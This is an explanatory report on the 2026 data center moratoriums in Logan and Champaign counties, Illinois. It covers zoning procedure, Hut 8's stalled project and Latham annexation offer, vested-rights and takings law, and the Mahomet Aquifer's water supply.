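In 2012 Logan County rezoned land for a limestone quarry, and the neighbors sued. They argued that the rezoning was void because the ZBA had broken several procedural rules, including section 5-12014 and section 13.3 of the county's ordinance. For example, witnesses at the ZBA hearings had not sworn an oath. The Illinois Appellate Court declined to consider these complaints in *Schreiner v. The County of Logan* (2021).

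The judges relied on section 5-12012.1 of the Counties Code, which requires courts to review a county board's decision on an application for a rezoning or other zoning amendment as a legislative act. In their view, a challenger can therefore succeed only by showing that the decision was so arbitrary that it had no rational connection to a proper purpose, or that the county denied the challenger constitutional due process, which in this setting means notice and a chance to be heard. A breach of the Counties Code is not enough by itself.

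This decision is the most serious obstacle to Hauge's reading. If it applied to the moratorium, Hut 8 would have had to show either that a one-year pause to study data centers was irrational, which would be hard to prove, or that the county had denied it a fair hearing. The county could also rely on the decision to ask the judge to ignore the lack of a hearing, even while admitting that the moratorium was an amendment.

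But the quarry case differs from Logan's moratorium in ways that favor Hut 8. The ZBA held hearings on the quarry, and the neighbors attended and could speak. The ZBA held no hearing on the moratorium, and public comment came after the vote. Section 5-12012.1 covers decisions on a "petition or application," and nobody had petitioned for the moratorium. A judge could reasonably find that the statute protects decisions made after flawed hearings but not those made without a hearing. The quarry decision is also nonprecedential, so other courts may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

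The quarry dispute also shows that the ZBA's hearing matters more than its recommendation. With one member absent, the ZBA split 2–2 and sent the county board no recommendation. The board still approved the rezoning, and the approval stood.

### What Hauge's opinion was worth, and who could have tested it

State law requires a state's attorney to advise county officers on legal questions that concern the county and to defend the county in court. The advice does not bind a judge, and a state's attorney cannot strike down an act of the county board. Hauge could also have asked the Illinois attorney general for a formal opinion, which courts take seriously but need not follow.

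The board could have rejected Hauge's advice and kept the moratorium, but it would then have gone to court with a lawyer who had already concluded that the other side was right. The board could also have asked Brown, Hay & Stephens, its outside firm for the data center ordinance, for a second opinion on the moratorium.

Hut 8 had the clearest reason to sue. If the zoning office had refused its applications, the company could have asked for a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes an official carry out a duty. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Equity Solar Illinois v. County of Grundy* (2026) summarizes a March 2026 mandamus decision that forced Grundy County, southwest of Chicago, to issue permits for solar farms. State law had taken away most of Grundy County's discretion, but Logan's board still had discretion over rezoning. Hut 8 could therefore probably have forced the county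 to consider its applications but not to approve them.

Hut 8 may also have faced a deadline to sue. Section 5-12012.1 allows 90 days to challenge a county's zoning decision in court. Counted from May 19, that period would have ended on August 17. The company didn't need to sue because Hauge's advice gave it what it wanted in June.

Opponents of the data center may also have had a remedy. Under the Logan County ordinance, any "person aggrieved" by a decision of the zoning officer can appeal to the ZBA within 30 days of written notice. An appeal normally stops further work on the matter until the ZBA has heard it. If Green's June 29 finding that Hut 8's applications were complete counted as such a decision, neighbors had until about July 29 to appeal and argue that the moratorium was still in force. It is uncertain whether a neighbor can appeal the mere acceptance of an application. Still,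 an appeal would have put the question before the ZBA, which Hauge said the board had bypassed, and a judge could have reviewed the ZBA's decision.

Residents can also sue after a final decision. Residents of Waverly sued over Sangamon County's approval of its first hyperscale data center (Raju, 2026, *County Board defends data center approval in court*). Most of the plaintiffs live within about a mile of the site. In September the judge scheduled a hearing on a motion to dismiss the case.

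### Could the board have adopted the moratorium again?

Under Hauge's reasoning, the board could still start over with a text amendment. A new vote would probably not have made the May moratorium valid after the fact. The new moratorium would have taken effect only when the board passed it.

The amendment would have needed careful drafting, because one sentence in the Park Ridge decision could mean that a local government has no power to suspend its zoning at all, even by ordinance. The judges also said that the city could change its zoning by following the statute, so a properly adopted amendment should be safe. A county could reduce the risk by wording the amendment as a temporary restriction on where data centers may locate, which fits its power to regulate land use, rather than as an order to the zoning officer to refuse paperwork.

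Time was the larger problem. Hauge gave his advice on June 18, and Hut 8's applications were complete by June 29. With 15 days' notice, the ZBA could not have held a hearing before early July, and a final vote would have come later. Champaign County planned on six weeks between its ZBA hearing and its board vote.

The moratorium might also not have had enough votes to pass. The six members who had supported it in May were still on the board, but they would have needed one more vote if the law required seven. The project's supporters could have tried to raise the threshold to nine by collecting signatures from 5 percent of the county's landowners, and the moratorium had no prospect of getting nine votes.

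### Did filing protect Hut 8 from later rules?

Illinois law gives developers some protection, through vested rights, when a county changes its zoning after they apply. A landowner who spends substantial money in good faith, relying on a building permit or on the probability of getting one, may be able to finish the project despite the change. Owning land under favorable zoning does not alone create this right.

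Under the pending ordinance doctrine, officials who are already considering a rule that would prohibit a project may delay its permit until they decide on the rule, provided the owner knows or should know about it. The Illinois Appellate Court (1959) adopted this doctrine in a case about Palatine, northwest of Chicago, drawing on decisions from New Jersey, New York and Texas.

The St. Clair County case shows how both doctrines work. The developers bought about two acres in February 1969 for $23,500 and hired an architect in May. The county had commissioned a land-use survey two years earlier, and it held public hearings on new zoning in July and October. The developers objected at the October hearing. On November 16, they applied for a permit to build 16 apartments, and on December 1 the county adopted zoning that prohibited the apartments.

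The Illinois Appellate Court ruled for the county. The new zoning had been under consideration before the developers applied, and they knew it. Their spending did not give them a vested right either, because the land was still worth about what they had paid and they had ordered the building plans after notice that the zoning might change. In Park Ridge, by contrast, the city started its study only after the oil company had applied. The court held that the company's rights were fixed when it applied, and that the city could not use a later zoning change to refuse the permit.

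In Logan County, the order of events helped Hut 8. Lincoln Daily News reported that by late April the proposed data center ordinance was moving through the planning commission and the zoning board of appeals. Hut 8 knew about the ordinance because it had suggested changes to the drafts. If the company had applied then, the county could have argued for holding the application until the county board voted. That argument would have been imperfect because the ordinance would have regulated data centers without prohibiting them.

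But the board rejected the ordinance on June 18, and Hut 8's applications were complete eleven days later. No proposal that could have justified a delay was pending between those dates. County leaders discussed new ordinances again in early July, but under the reasoning in the Park Ridge case, rules proposed after an application come too late to block it.

The board might have avoided this by sending a new moratorium to the ZBA on the night of June 18. It would not have had to finish the process before Hut 8 applied, because the doctrine covers proposals still under consideration. The county could then have cited a pending proposal, although a judge might have found one that was only days old insufficient, especially since St. Clair County had spent more than two years on its zoning.

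Hut 8's advantage is limited. In Park Ridge, the zoning already allowed a filling station, so the company was entitled to its permit. Hut 8 still needed the board's approval, which the board could refuse as easily under the existing rules as under new ones. Hut 8 also could not easily claim that it had spent money expecting a permit, given the months of public opposition and two moratoriums.

Hut 8's position would become much stronger after an approval. If the board rezoned the land and the company obtained a building permit and began construction, a later board would find it hard to stop the project by changing the rules. Timing mattered to both sides because several board members were due to leave.

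### Would a valid moratorium amount to a taking of property?

Even if a county follows every required step, its moratorium can still be challenged as unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and a regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far. The leading case on temporary moratoriums is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2002.

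The agency had stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a regional plan. Landowners argued that they could make no economic use of their land during that time, and that this alone entitled them to compensation. The Court disagreed, 6–3. The majority reasoned that land does not lose all its value during a temporary ban, because the value recovers when the ban ends. In dissent, Chief Justice William Rehnquist counted the ban as lasting almost six years, because the owners still could not build after the 32 months ended. He compared it to the government taking a six-year lease of the land without paying.

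Under the decision, a landowner can still challenge a moratorium by asking a court to weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the nature of the government's action. The majority also suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism, but Logan's and Champaign's were both limited to twelve months.

A takings claim against Logan's moratorium would have been weak on these factors. The land near Latham was farmland, and its owners could keep farming it. Nobody could have counted on building a data center there, because the zoning did not allow one without the board's approval. Hut 8's best evidence of harm would have been the risk of missing its deadline with Ameren. But that risk came mainly from Ameren's schedule, and Hut 8 knew when it chose the site that it would need a rezoning.

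Compensation is also a separate question from whether a moratorium is valid. In the Lombard case, the Illinois Appellate Court upheld the order to issue the owners' building permits, but the owners received no damages for the delay because the trial judge had refused to award any and they did not properly pursue the point on appeal.

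## What became of the Hut 8 project after the moratorium fell?

Hut 8 could apply again once the moratorium fell, but its project soon stalled. In July 2026 the company sought approval from Logan County and the village of Latham at the same time. The village president found that the Latham plan lacked the votes, and Hauge found technical mistakes in the county applications. On July 31 the county took the applications off its August agendas, which is their last known status.

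### Two requests to the county

Hut 8 requested industrial zoning or, failing that, a conditional use on agricultural land, and it described the project in nearly opposite ways in the two requests. For industrial zoning, it argued that nearby high-voltage lines and fiber-optic cables made the site "a natural and logical extension" of the area's industry, according to Illinois Times' *Data center moratorium declared invalid* (2026). For the conditional use, it described a quiet neighbor for farms, with little traffic, no equipment stored in view, and wide setbacks and landscaping.

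Rezoning would give the county less control. The county's ordinance had no restrictions on data centers on industrial land, according to a Lincoln Daily News report on a committee meeting held before DeRoss left the board. Hauge had suggested making them a conditional use on industrial land as well, so that a developer would still need individual approval after a rezoning. Fitzpatrick thought more regulation would give the board more say. DeRoss pointed out that any new rule would also cover industrial land already in use, and the committee decided to ask Green about it. A rezoning would also stay with the land if Hut 8 sold it or never built, and the next owner could use it for anything the industrial zone allows.

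The board could attach conditions to a conditional use approval, but without a data center ordinance it would have to negotiate each one with the applicant. The ordinance that failed in June would have set many of those conditions in advance, including a requirement to plan for decommissioning the site, Nelson told Illinois Times.

The county had expected to have such rules by then. In February, Logan County's *Zoning/HUT 8 Questions and answers* (2026) explained that Hut 8 had withdrawn its first application to give the county more time to work on requirements for data centers. When Hut 8 applied again about four months later, the county still had no requirements.

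The board could still refuse both requests, and neighbors could make the rezoning harder to pass. Under section 5-12014 of the Counties Code, a written protest from the owners of land along at least 20 percent of a site's perimeter raises the required vote to nine of the board's twelve members. Only five had voted for the data center ordinance in June. Hut 8 had a practical reason to request a conditional use as well, because a conditional use does not amend the zoning and so the protest rule should not apply to it.

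### The offer to Latham

On July 22, Illinois Times reported that Hut 8 had also asked Latham to annex the site and set the zoning itself. The company offered the village $8 million to $11 million a year, or roughly $23,000 to $31,000 for each of its 350 residents. The payments would have begun once the data center was running and totaled $120 million to $165 million over 15 years.

Theodore Allen, Latham's village president, had opposed the data center when Hut 8 first proposed it to the county. He changed his mind after learning what the village could gain. Latham's homes use individual septic systems, and Allen wanted to build a sewer system, improve the water supply and fix up the parks. He also thought the data center was coming "one way or the other."

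Irwin, the Hut 8 vice president, said the plan would connect the project's benefits more directly with the nearest village and give its officials "direct, hands-on oversight." Opponents replied that Latham had even fewer resources than the county to make Hut 8 obey local codes and keep its promises. Their objection was strong because Hut 8's money, which could have paid for inspectors and consultants, would have arrived only after the data center opened. By then, the village would already have approved the plans and overseen construction.

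The plan could also have weakened the county's financial position. Irwin said the county, the Mount Pulaski schools and other local bodies would still receive their property taxes. But in April he had offered to write Hut 8's $65 million guarantee into a county conditional use permit. If Latham controlled the zoning, the county would not issue that permit and would need a separate contract to enforce the guarantee.

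Residents had little time to study the terms. The village board planned to hold a public hearing and vote on the same evening, August 3. Less than two weeks earlier, village attorney James Jankowicz was still reviewing drafts by Hut 8's lawyers. He said the final document would be ready in a few days and that people could get it through a Freedom of Information Act request.

### When an annexation agreement moves zoning control

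Illinois villages can annex only land that touches their boundary. Courts look for a substantial shared border, so a village generally can't reach a distant site by annexing a narrow strip along a road. Other people's property lay between Latham and the data center site. Jankowicz told Illinois Times that the annexation would take effect only if those owners petitioned to have their own land annexed, which would not happen until after the August 3 vote. An owner whose land was needed to connect the site to the village could therefore have held up the annexation by not petitioning.

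But Latham could have gained control of the zoning much sooner. The Illinois Municipal Code lets a village sign an annexation agreement with the owners of land that does not yet touch its boundary. The agreement can last up to 20 years, and the village can annex the land once it does touch the boundary. In most Illinois counties, including Logan, the village's ordinances can apply to the land as soon as the agreement is in force. Hut 8 did not own the farm fields, so their owners would have had to sign too. If they had signed and the village board had approved, Latham's zoning could have replaced the county's even if no landowner in between ever petitioned for annexation.

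Under the same part of the Code, if the land is within 1.5 miles of the village boundary, the village takes control and the county board has no say. If it is farther, the county board can keep control by a vote of two thirds of its members.

Reports differ on whether Hut 8's site is within 1.5 miles of Latham. Illinois Times gave the distance as two miles on July 22 but later as one mile, the same figure it had published in December, when Green said he had been told the site was a mile west of the village. These are probably round numbers, and neither report specifies whether the distance is from the village boundary or its center. If the 200-acre site is square, it is more than half a mile across, so one edge could be within 1.5 miles of the village and the other beyond it.

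If the site was beyond the line, the county board would have needed eight votes to keep control. The six members who had supported the moratorium might have found the other two among the project's supporters, since Hut 8's plan would have taken the decision, and perhaps the $65 million guarantee, away from the whole board.

The delay between the agreement and the annexation was also a risk for Latham. According to Illinois Times, the payments depended on the village annexing the site after the owners of the land in between had petitioned for annexation. But Latham could have gained control of the zoning as soon as the agreement took effect. If those owners had refused to petition, the village might have had to regulate a $5 billion data center without any right to the payments. Jankowicz, who was considering changes to the drafts, could have addressed this by making the new zoning depend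 on the annexation too.

### How both plans stalled

Allen at first thought that three of the other four village board members liked the plan, but by July 23 he had informally polled the trustees and concluded that it would fail. The Municipal Code requires two thirds of a village's president and trustees to approve an annexation agreement, which in Latham means four of five. Allen and three trustees would have been exactly enough, so the plan could have failed if one of them changed their mind.

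Trustee Ryan Virden told Illinois Times that he opposed the plan no matter how much it paid, and that residents' concerns about noise and light had confirmed his view. "People move out to the rural areas for peace and quiet," he said.

Accounts differ on whether Hut 8 gave up on Latham. Allen said that when he phoned the company with the result of his poll, it agreed to withdraw its application and focus on the county. On July 28, however, Jankowicz announced that the August 3 meeting was canceled, without giving a reason or a new date. He wrote that the application "has not been withdrawn." Hut 8 would not comment. The application therefore formally remained before a village board that seemed unlikely to approve it.

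By July 22, Hauge was already arguing with Hut 8's lawyers over whether a technical error meant that the company had to resubmit its county applications, which would delay the hearings from August to September. On July 31 the county canceled the ZBA meeting planned for August 6. Green told Illinois Times that the applications had been "tabled," and that neither the Regional Planning Commission nor the county board would take them up in August. Hauge had decided that the mistakes disqualified the applications, and Hut 8 disagreed.

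Illinois Times did not report what the mistakes were, and Hauge did not respond to its questions, so it is hard to say whether he was being fussy or careful. Even a small error, such as a wrong parcel number, could make the public notice of a hearing defective and give opponents grounds to challenge an approval. Green had deemed the applications complete on June 29, but an application can include every required part and still contain errors.

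In July, Hauge held Hut 8 to the rules over its lawyers' objections, which is some evidence that he was not simply yielding to the company's threat of a lawsuit in June.

The delay also gave the county a second chance to write rules. If Hut 8 had to file new applications, the county could have argued under the pending ordinance doctrine that they were subject to any restriction under formal consideration by then. Hut 8 could have answered that it was only correcting its June applications and should keep the original date. Green's explanation is consistent with both arguments, because "tabled" suggests that the applications were still pending, but he also spoke of Hut 8 resubmitting them.

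This would have been the time to send a properly prepared moratorium or a revised data center ordinance to the ZBA. With 15 days' notice, the ZBA could have held a hearing in late August, before the earliest date it could have considered Hut 8's corrected applications.

### August to December 2026

It is unclear whether either side used that time. Green said the county could consider corrected applications in September at the earliest, but when Illinois Times asked whether it would, he replied, "We will see where it goes." Hut 8 is not known to have resubmitted its application, withdrawn or sued after July 31, and the county board is not known to have passed a new ordinance or moratorium. *Statewide*, a November 6 public radio program about the appeal of data centers for struggling communities (Crawford, 2026), used a drawing of the Latham site with a description that still called it "proposed."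 This is weak evidence because the description may be older than the program, but it is consistent with a project that had neither started construction nor clearly ended.

According to Hut 8's project page, construction would begin only after both the county and the utilities had approved the project, and the company would then build three data halls and switch them on in phases. Hut 8 has not publicly explained how it would regain the Ameren contract that, according to Green, it lost because of the moratorium. If Green was right about the two-year wait to reapply, winning the zoning vote in the fall of 2026 would not have allowed the data center to open soon.

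A public vote in November also seems not to have happened. Nelson said in June that he would look into a ballot question asking generally whether people in Logan County wanted a data center, Lincoln Daily News reported. State election law requires a local board to approve such a question at least 79 days before the election, or by August 17 in 2026. The county board's regular August meeting was on August 18, one day too late, so members would have had to act in July or call a special meeting. The result would have been advisory, so the board could have approved or rejected Hut 8's applications regardless.

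The November election for the county board could matter more. The data center ordinance had failed by a single vote in June, so one or two new members could change the result of a vote on Hut 8. Allison Isely, a Lincoln resident who opposed the data center, was collecting signatures in the spring to run as an independent in District 5, according to Illinois Times. DeRoss, who had leaned toward the project, was still on the ballot after his resignation and told Illinois Times that he had not decided whether to withdraw. It is unclear who won these seats or how the new members view the project. Under state law, new members take office on the first Monday in December, December 7, so the board that had voted on both moratoriums, apart from any vacancies and replacements, stayed in charge through the fall.

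## How did Champaign County adopt its one-year pause?

Champaign County adopted its moratorium as an amendment to its zoning ordinance, after holding the kind of public hearing that Logan County had skipped. A committee authorized the hearing on February 5, 2026, and the county board passed the amendment on April 23. Illinois Times reported the vote as 11–3, but the official minutes, Champaign County Board's *Resume of Minutes of Regular Meeting of the County Board* (2026), record it as 15–0. Members disagreed only about the length, voting 12–3 for twelve months instead of nine.

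The difference matters because the moratorium needed a majority of the whole board. The board had 22 members in April, so eleven votes would have been one too few.

### Why the county wanted a pause

The county wrote its data center rules in 2022, when it was dealing with very small facilities. In April 2026, John Hall, the zoning director, listed five of them in a memo included in the Champaign County Board's *Data Center Activities Task Force* (2026). Together they cover about 8,300 square feet and are rated at 12 megawatts, compared with 648 megawatts for the CyrusOne data center that Sangamon County had just approved.

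*Case 196-AT-26 Preliminary Memorandum* (Campo and Hall, 2026) explained that under the 2022 rules, a data center needs a special use permit from the ZBA. In a zone that allows data centers, the ZBA's appointed members could therefore have approved a very large one without a vote by the elected county board. Hall drafted stricter rules that would have given the decision to the county board, but the land use committee put them off until June and turned to the moratorium.

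Developers had already been asking about land. Hall told the task force that one company had inquired about 300 acres in the "Rising area" west of Champaign and never followed up. County board member Aaron Esry said the company had also introduced itself to five members of the board. Another task force member had heard that someone was approaching landowners south of Mahomet about a large data center. Hall would not name the company, saying in CU-CitizenAccess' *Champaign County put brakes on “mystery” data centers* (2026) that the name was not public information unless the company applied. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the county board's October statement that no hyperscale developer had approached it, unless the board meant formal proposals.

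In January 2025, Champaign County imposed a twelve-month moratorium on carbon sequestration, the underground storage of carbon dioxide. Hall's office reused much of that moratorium's wording for data centers and drafted the new text with help from the state's attorney's office before any committee voted on it. In Logan County, by contrast, Hauge gave the board his view a month after its final vote.

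### The task force

The county board created the task force on February 19 to draft permanent rules while the moratorium went through its own hearing and votes. Champaign County's *Data Center Activities Task Force* lists seats for the building trades council, the Farm Bureau, the Economic Development Corporation, Prairie Rivers Network, two community members and three county board members. The land use committee had removed several other organizations from the proposed list, including the utilities Ameren and Illinois American Water, according to the minutes in Champaign County Board's *Environment and Land Use Committee Agenda* (2026). The task force could still invite the two utilities, which would supply a data center's power and water, to speak.

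Emily Rodriguez, a county board member, became chair, and Esry became vice chair. The other members included Andrew Rehn of Prairie Rivers Network and Kevin Sage, president of the building trades council. Rehn and Sage disagreed about how long the moratorium should last.

The task force first met on March 23 and had three months to make recommendations, but it missed that deadline. Its draft, Champaign County's *Data Center Task Force DRAFT Text Amendment* (2026), is dated July 29, and the task force was still asking residents for comments at the end of August.

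### The zoning board's hearing

The county planned to hold the ZBA hearing on March 12 but postponed it at short notice, as Chambana Today's *Champaign County zoning meeting on data center moratorium postponed* reported that day. The ZBA met on March 19 and recommended the moratorium 4–0, with two members absent. ZBA member Brian Andersen had emailed that day that he favored sensible zoning requirements but that a moratorium would cost the county the benefits of data centers. He was presumably one of the two absent members, since nobody voted no.

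IPM Newsroom reported that the ZBA heard from dozens of residents in favor of a moratorium. The county's written summary lists ten speakers, nine of whom supported it. They talked about water, electricity, noise and what would happen to the buildings after a data center closed. Sarah Nixon opposed any rules that would allow large data centers, while Rehn said he didn't object to data centers themselves but wanted limits on what they could do.

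Four construction unions and union councils had written to oppose the moratorium. Jordan Mueller of an electrical workers' local argued that it would put "thousands of high-quality jobs" and millions in tax revenue at risk.

The ZBA also had to judge whether the moratorium fit the county's land use plan. It found the moratorium necessary to achieve the plan's goal for natural resources, which includes policies on protecting the Mahomet Aquifer. The staff's draft findings gave thin reasoning for this. Under several groundwater policies, Campo and Hall repeated that the moratorium would give the county board time to write rules, but they did not estimate how much water a data center might use. Their reasoning is probably enough for a temporary measure whose stated purpose is research, but permanent limits would need better evidence.

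### Six, nine or twelve months

When the land use committee took up the proposal on April 9, Sage asked for six months instead of twelve. Rodriguez moved for six months so that the board would check on progress at that point, but nobody seconded her motion. Hall said the county would need at least eight months to finish permanent rules under its normal procedure. He also warned that rushing local municipalities might provoke formal protests.

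John Farney, who hoped a data center's taxes would help with the county's expenses, then proposed shortening the moratorium from twelve months to nine. Champaign County Board's *Environment and Land Use Committee Minutes* (2026) record a 4–1 vote for the change. Esry voted no, preferring to keep twelve months and end the moratorium early if the rules were ready.

Two weeks later, more than a hundred people filled the county board's meeting room, and the official minutes list 22 who spoke about data centers. Nine asked for a twelve-month pause, and three union officers asked for nine months. The other ten spoke against data centers, with no recorded preference on the length of a pause. Some residents wanted the county to go further. WAND (2026) reported that one urged the board to discuss how to "stop hyperscale AI data centers in our community."

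Rodriguez, who had asked for six months on April 9, now proposed twelve. She told the board this was mainly because staff lacked the capacity to finish in nine, IPM Newsroom reported. Rehn and other residents also wanted to see what the state legislature would do. One bill then in committee, the POWER Act, would have made data centers pay for their own energy and set environmental rules for the largest ones. If it had passed after the county finished its own rules, the county might have had to rewrite them.

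Amy Young, an Urbana resident who later joined the task force, called twelve months of due diligence "our legal insurance policy." She thought a shorter moratorium could lead to legal fights with developers. Her argument makes sense if the danger is that the moratorium would end before the new rules took effect, because a developer could then apply under the 2022 rules.

The unions' position had changed considerably since March, when they opposed any moratorium. Krissy Webber of Roofers Local 97 said that nine months would give the county time to bring in experts and write clear policies, and that beyond some point more time does not improve a policy. Responding to the complaint that data centers create mostly temporary jobs, Sage said that all construction jobs are temporary and that he had never had a permanent one as a pipefitter.

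The county's carbon moratorium gives Webber's argument some support, because it suggests that a longer deadline does not guarantee that a county will finish its rules. The board extended the moratorium by six months in December 2025, and by March 2026 Hall was asking for six more because the rules were still unfinished.

But the longer pause Esry and Rehn favored had a practical advantage, because the board could end a twelve-month moratorium early, while extending a nine-month one would require another zoning amendment and ZBA hearing. Events since April also support their position. A nine-month moratorium would have expired in mid-January 2027. Jennifer Locke, the board's chair, had estimated that rules reaching the ZBA in August could come to the county board in November or December, but the task force still had the draft at the end of August.

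Farney, Cagle and Wiggs voted against the longer period, then joined the other twelve members present in passing the moratorium. Seven members were absent. The minutes list no protest. A valid protest would have raised the requirement to three quarters of the full board, or 17 votes, and the moratorium would have failed because only 15 members were present.

### What the moratorium does

The moratorium, Ordinance No. 2026-9, temporarily prohibits data centers with at least 10,000 square feet of processing area so that the county board can study their effect on groundwater and adopt rules for them. The committee and the board changed only the moratorium's duration in the ZBA's draft.

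The county may not approve a large data center proposed during the moratorium. If a proposal was already pending when the moratorium took effect, the county must hold it until the moratorium ends. The draft does not forbid developers from filing applications, although Prairie Rivers Network's *Champaign County Approves 12-Month Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) described the measure as a pause in accepting proposals.

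In February, Hall told the land use committee that the county considers a complete application under the rules in force when the developer files it. A company that filed during the moratorium might therefore claim the right to be reviewed under the lenient 2022 rules once the moratorium ended. The county could reply that the company knew new rules were on the way, an argument that helped St. Clair County win its apartment case.

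Existing data centers may keep operating, and developers may still propose small ones, according to Mahomet Daily's *Champaign County Board Places Yearlong Halt on Large Data Centers*. The moratorium covers only the unincorporated area, so it does not affect the University of Illinois's 88,000-square-foot computing facility in the city of Champaign. It also did not stop Clean Cloud Energy, which Bottar named as the developer that held talks with the village of Mahomet.

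The threshold depends on floor area alone, so the moratorium would not cover a small building full of powerful equipment. Hall calculated that 10,000 square feet could hold 24 megawatts of equipment at the density of the data center in Rantoul, or 36 megawatts at the density of CyrusOne's project. The CyrusOne figure appears to be a mistake. Hall's table lists 182,000 square feet of building area for the project, but his note describes four buildings of 325 by 1,400 feet, which total 1.82 million square feet. The corrected figure is about 3.6 megawatts. The Rantoul figure is still twice the combined rating of the county's five existing data centers, and the task force later decided to include a power limit in its definition.

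The draft also contains a smaller error. It numbers the duration clause 5.5.2, the same number as the duration clause in the carbon moratorium, and the board's April 23 motion used that number too. A judge would probably understand what the board meant, but a technical error of some kind was enough to hold up Hut 8's applications in Logan County.

Rehn told the board that the moratorium would end once the county finished its permanent rules. Under the draft, however, it ends only after 365 days or when the board revokes it, and Hall planned to write an early end into the permanent ordinance. The board could also extend the moratorium, as Hall had said in January.

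### July 2026

In July, with the moratorium in force, county officials were working on the details of the permanent rules. The July 13 agenda in Champaign County Board's *Data Center Activities Task Force* (2026) lists one item of new business, a memo on backup generators, noise, vibration and minimum distances from neighbors. Members discussed complaint hotlines, how the county would pay for monitoring and whether the soil could recover after a data center closed, according to a short summary in Govly's *Data Center Activities Task Force* (2026). Govly also reported that no proposals were pending and that companies were waiting for the rules. If that is accurate, the moratorium was delaying companies that were interested in the county.

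At the full county board's meeting on July 23, residents spent the public comment period on license plate cameras and a resolution calling for the county clerk to resign. Two of the speakers, Stuart Levy and Bhavana Bheem, had spoken against data centers in April. The minutes, Champaign County Board's *Resume of Minutes of Regular Meeting of the County Board* (2026), do not mention data centers. At the meeting, the board filled a vacancy with Chyna Figueroa-Dixon, who had asked it for a twelve-month moratorium in April.

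### The two counties compared

| Step | Logan County | Champaign County |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Motion | Zoning text amendment |
| Public hearing | None before the ZBA | ZBA hearing, March 19 |
| ZBA vote | None | 4–0 in favor |
| Committee | Recommended 90 days, May 13 | Cut twelve months to nine, April 9 |
| County board vote | 6–3 for twelve months, May 19 | 15–0 for twelve months, April 23 |
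| Live application | None pending; Hut 8 had withdrawn its first in December | None; inquiries only |
| Outcome | State's attorney declared it invalid in June, and Hut 8 applied | In force until April 2027 |

The hearing is the most important legal difference between the two counties. The ZBA's vote mattered less because it is only advisory. The size of the majority also matters legally. Champaign's 15 votes were three more than it needed, while Logan's six may have been one short of the number required.

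Champaign County also filed its moratorium as a numbered zoning case, with Hall, the zoning administrator, as the petitioner. That filing would give Champaign County a better claim than Logan County to the deference that judges owe to decisions on a "petition or application."

The presence of a developer made a legal challenge much more likely in Logan County. In Champaign County, a company that had only asked about land had little to gain from a lawsuit, especially if it could wait a year and see the new rules. The developer's presence did not affect whether either moratorium was valid, and neither did the crowds, the unions' letters, or the committees' votes on length, since both boards chose twelve months.

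Nobody is known to have challenged Champaign County's moratorium. In September, Locke said no data centers were planned in the county, according to IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County residents share concerns about data centers* (2026). If the 90-day limit for contesting a county zoning decision applies, it ran out on July 22. An extension past April 2027 would be a new decision that a developer could contest, and judges might be more skeptical of a moratorium that lasted more than a year.

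## How much water could data centers take from the Mahomet Aquifer?

A 500-megawatt data center that cooled its servers by evaporating groundwater could take roughly 1 million to 6 million gallons a day from the Mahomet Aquifer. People already pump more than 200 million gallons a day from it, so the aquifer as a whole could probably supply several such data centers. The risk to neighbors' wells is more serious, because pumping lowers the water level most near the pump. Hut 8's planned data center in Logan County would use far less, up to about 9,000 gallons a day, if the company builds and runs it as described.

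### A buried valley full of sand

The aquifer consists of sand and gravel with water between the grains. It fills a valley that a river cut into the bedrock before glaciers reached Illinois. Meltwater from the early ice sheets left the sand there more than 500,000 years ago, and later glaciers covered most of it with till, a dense mixture that is mostly clay and silt. The main study of how much water the aquifer can supply is *Meeting East-Central Illinois Water Needs to 2050* (Roadcap, Knapp and colleagues, 2011), a report from the Illinois State Water Survey. It puts the aquifer's area at about 3,940 square miles.

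Geologists have had to work out the aquifer's shape mostly from drilling records. *The Future of Science of the Mahomet Aquifer* (Brown, Thomason and Mwakanyamale, 2018) reports that C. Leland Horberg of the Illinois State Geological Survey identified the sand during World War II from drillers' reports on three wells near the village of Mahomet. More recently, helicopters have flown over Champaign County sending electromagnetic pulses up to 600 feet into the ground. In February 2026, the county board received the Survey's draft report on the results, *Geophysical Mapping of the Mahomet Aquifer using Airborne Electromagnetic Method* (2026).

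The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Sole Source Aquifer Designation of the Mahomet Aquifer System in East-Central Illinois* (2015) estimates that the aquifer provides 53 million gallons of drinking water a day to more than 500,000 people, and another 170 million gallons a day to farms, factories and other users with their own supplies. The total is close to the 220 million gallons a day reported by a state panel, the Mahomet Aquifer Protection Task Force (2018). Prairie Rivers Network's *Mahomet Aquifer* gives figures of nearly 1 million people and about 100 million gallons a day, which are hard to reconcile with the government estimates.

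Irrigation accounts for much of the pumping, especially in the sandy west. It has grown faster than the Water Survey expected, while household and industrial demand has grown more slowly, according to *Beneath the Surface*, a 2024 article from the University of Illinois's Prairie Research Institute, which includes both state surveys.

### How the water comes back

Rain and leaking streams refill the aquifer, a process called recharge. In Mason County, in the west, the sand lies at the surface and takes in almost 11 inches of water a year. Across most of the rest of the aquifer, including Champaign County, less than an inch a year seeps through the till. Some water also enters through gaps in the till that connect the deep sand to shallower layers or to rivers.

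Pumping speeds up recharge to some extent. As wells lower the water level in the aquifer, more water moves down from the ground above, and less flows out into rivers. Roadcap and colleagues modeled an increase in pumping of 262 million gallons a day between 1930 and 2050. Additional recharge supplied about 150 million gallons a day of that increase, and streams lost about 99 million.

Ana Barros, who heads civil and environmental engineering at the University of Illinois, is more worried about the supply. In IPM Newsroom's *What happens if new data centers come to C-U*, she called the aquifer small and isolated and said it "may not be renewable." It is small compared with aquifers that cross several states. But Roadcap and colleagues cite chemical tests showing that the water under Champaign County resembles modern rain, with little or none more than 11,000 years old. This suggests that new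 water reaches the aquifer there, although it doesn't show how quickly.

Urbana resident John Marlin said at Champaign County's zoning hearing in March that much of the aquifer's local recharge comes from the Sangamon River, which had been unusually low, IPM Newsroom reported. The Water Survey's measurements partly support him. Near Monticello, southwest of Champaign, water levels in the aquifer rise within days of a storm on the river. Over about a year, the river there lost water to the ground overall, and three quarters of that water entered during storms. A year with few floods would therefore bring less recharge.

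The aquifer is well protected against a single dry year because it holds so much water and that water moves so slowly. It is less protected against repeated droughts. At a monitoring well near Champaign, the water level fell 5 to 10 feet after each of five dry periods between 1953 and 2000 and never fully recovered. Roadcap and colleagues did not know why, but they suggested that the shallow sands above the aquifer might be drying out and passing less water down.

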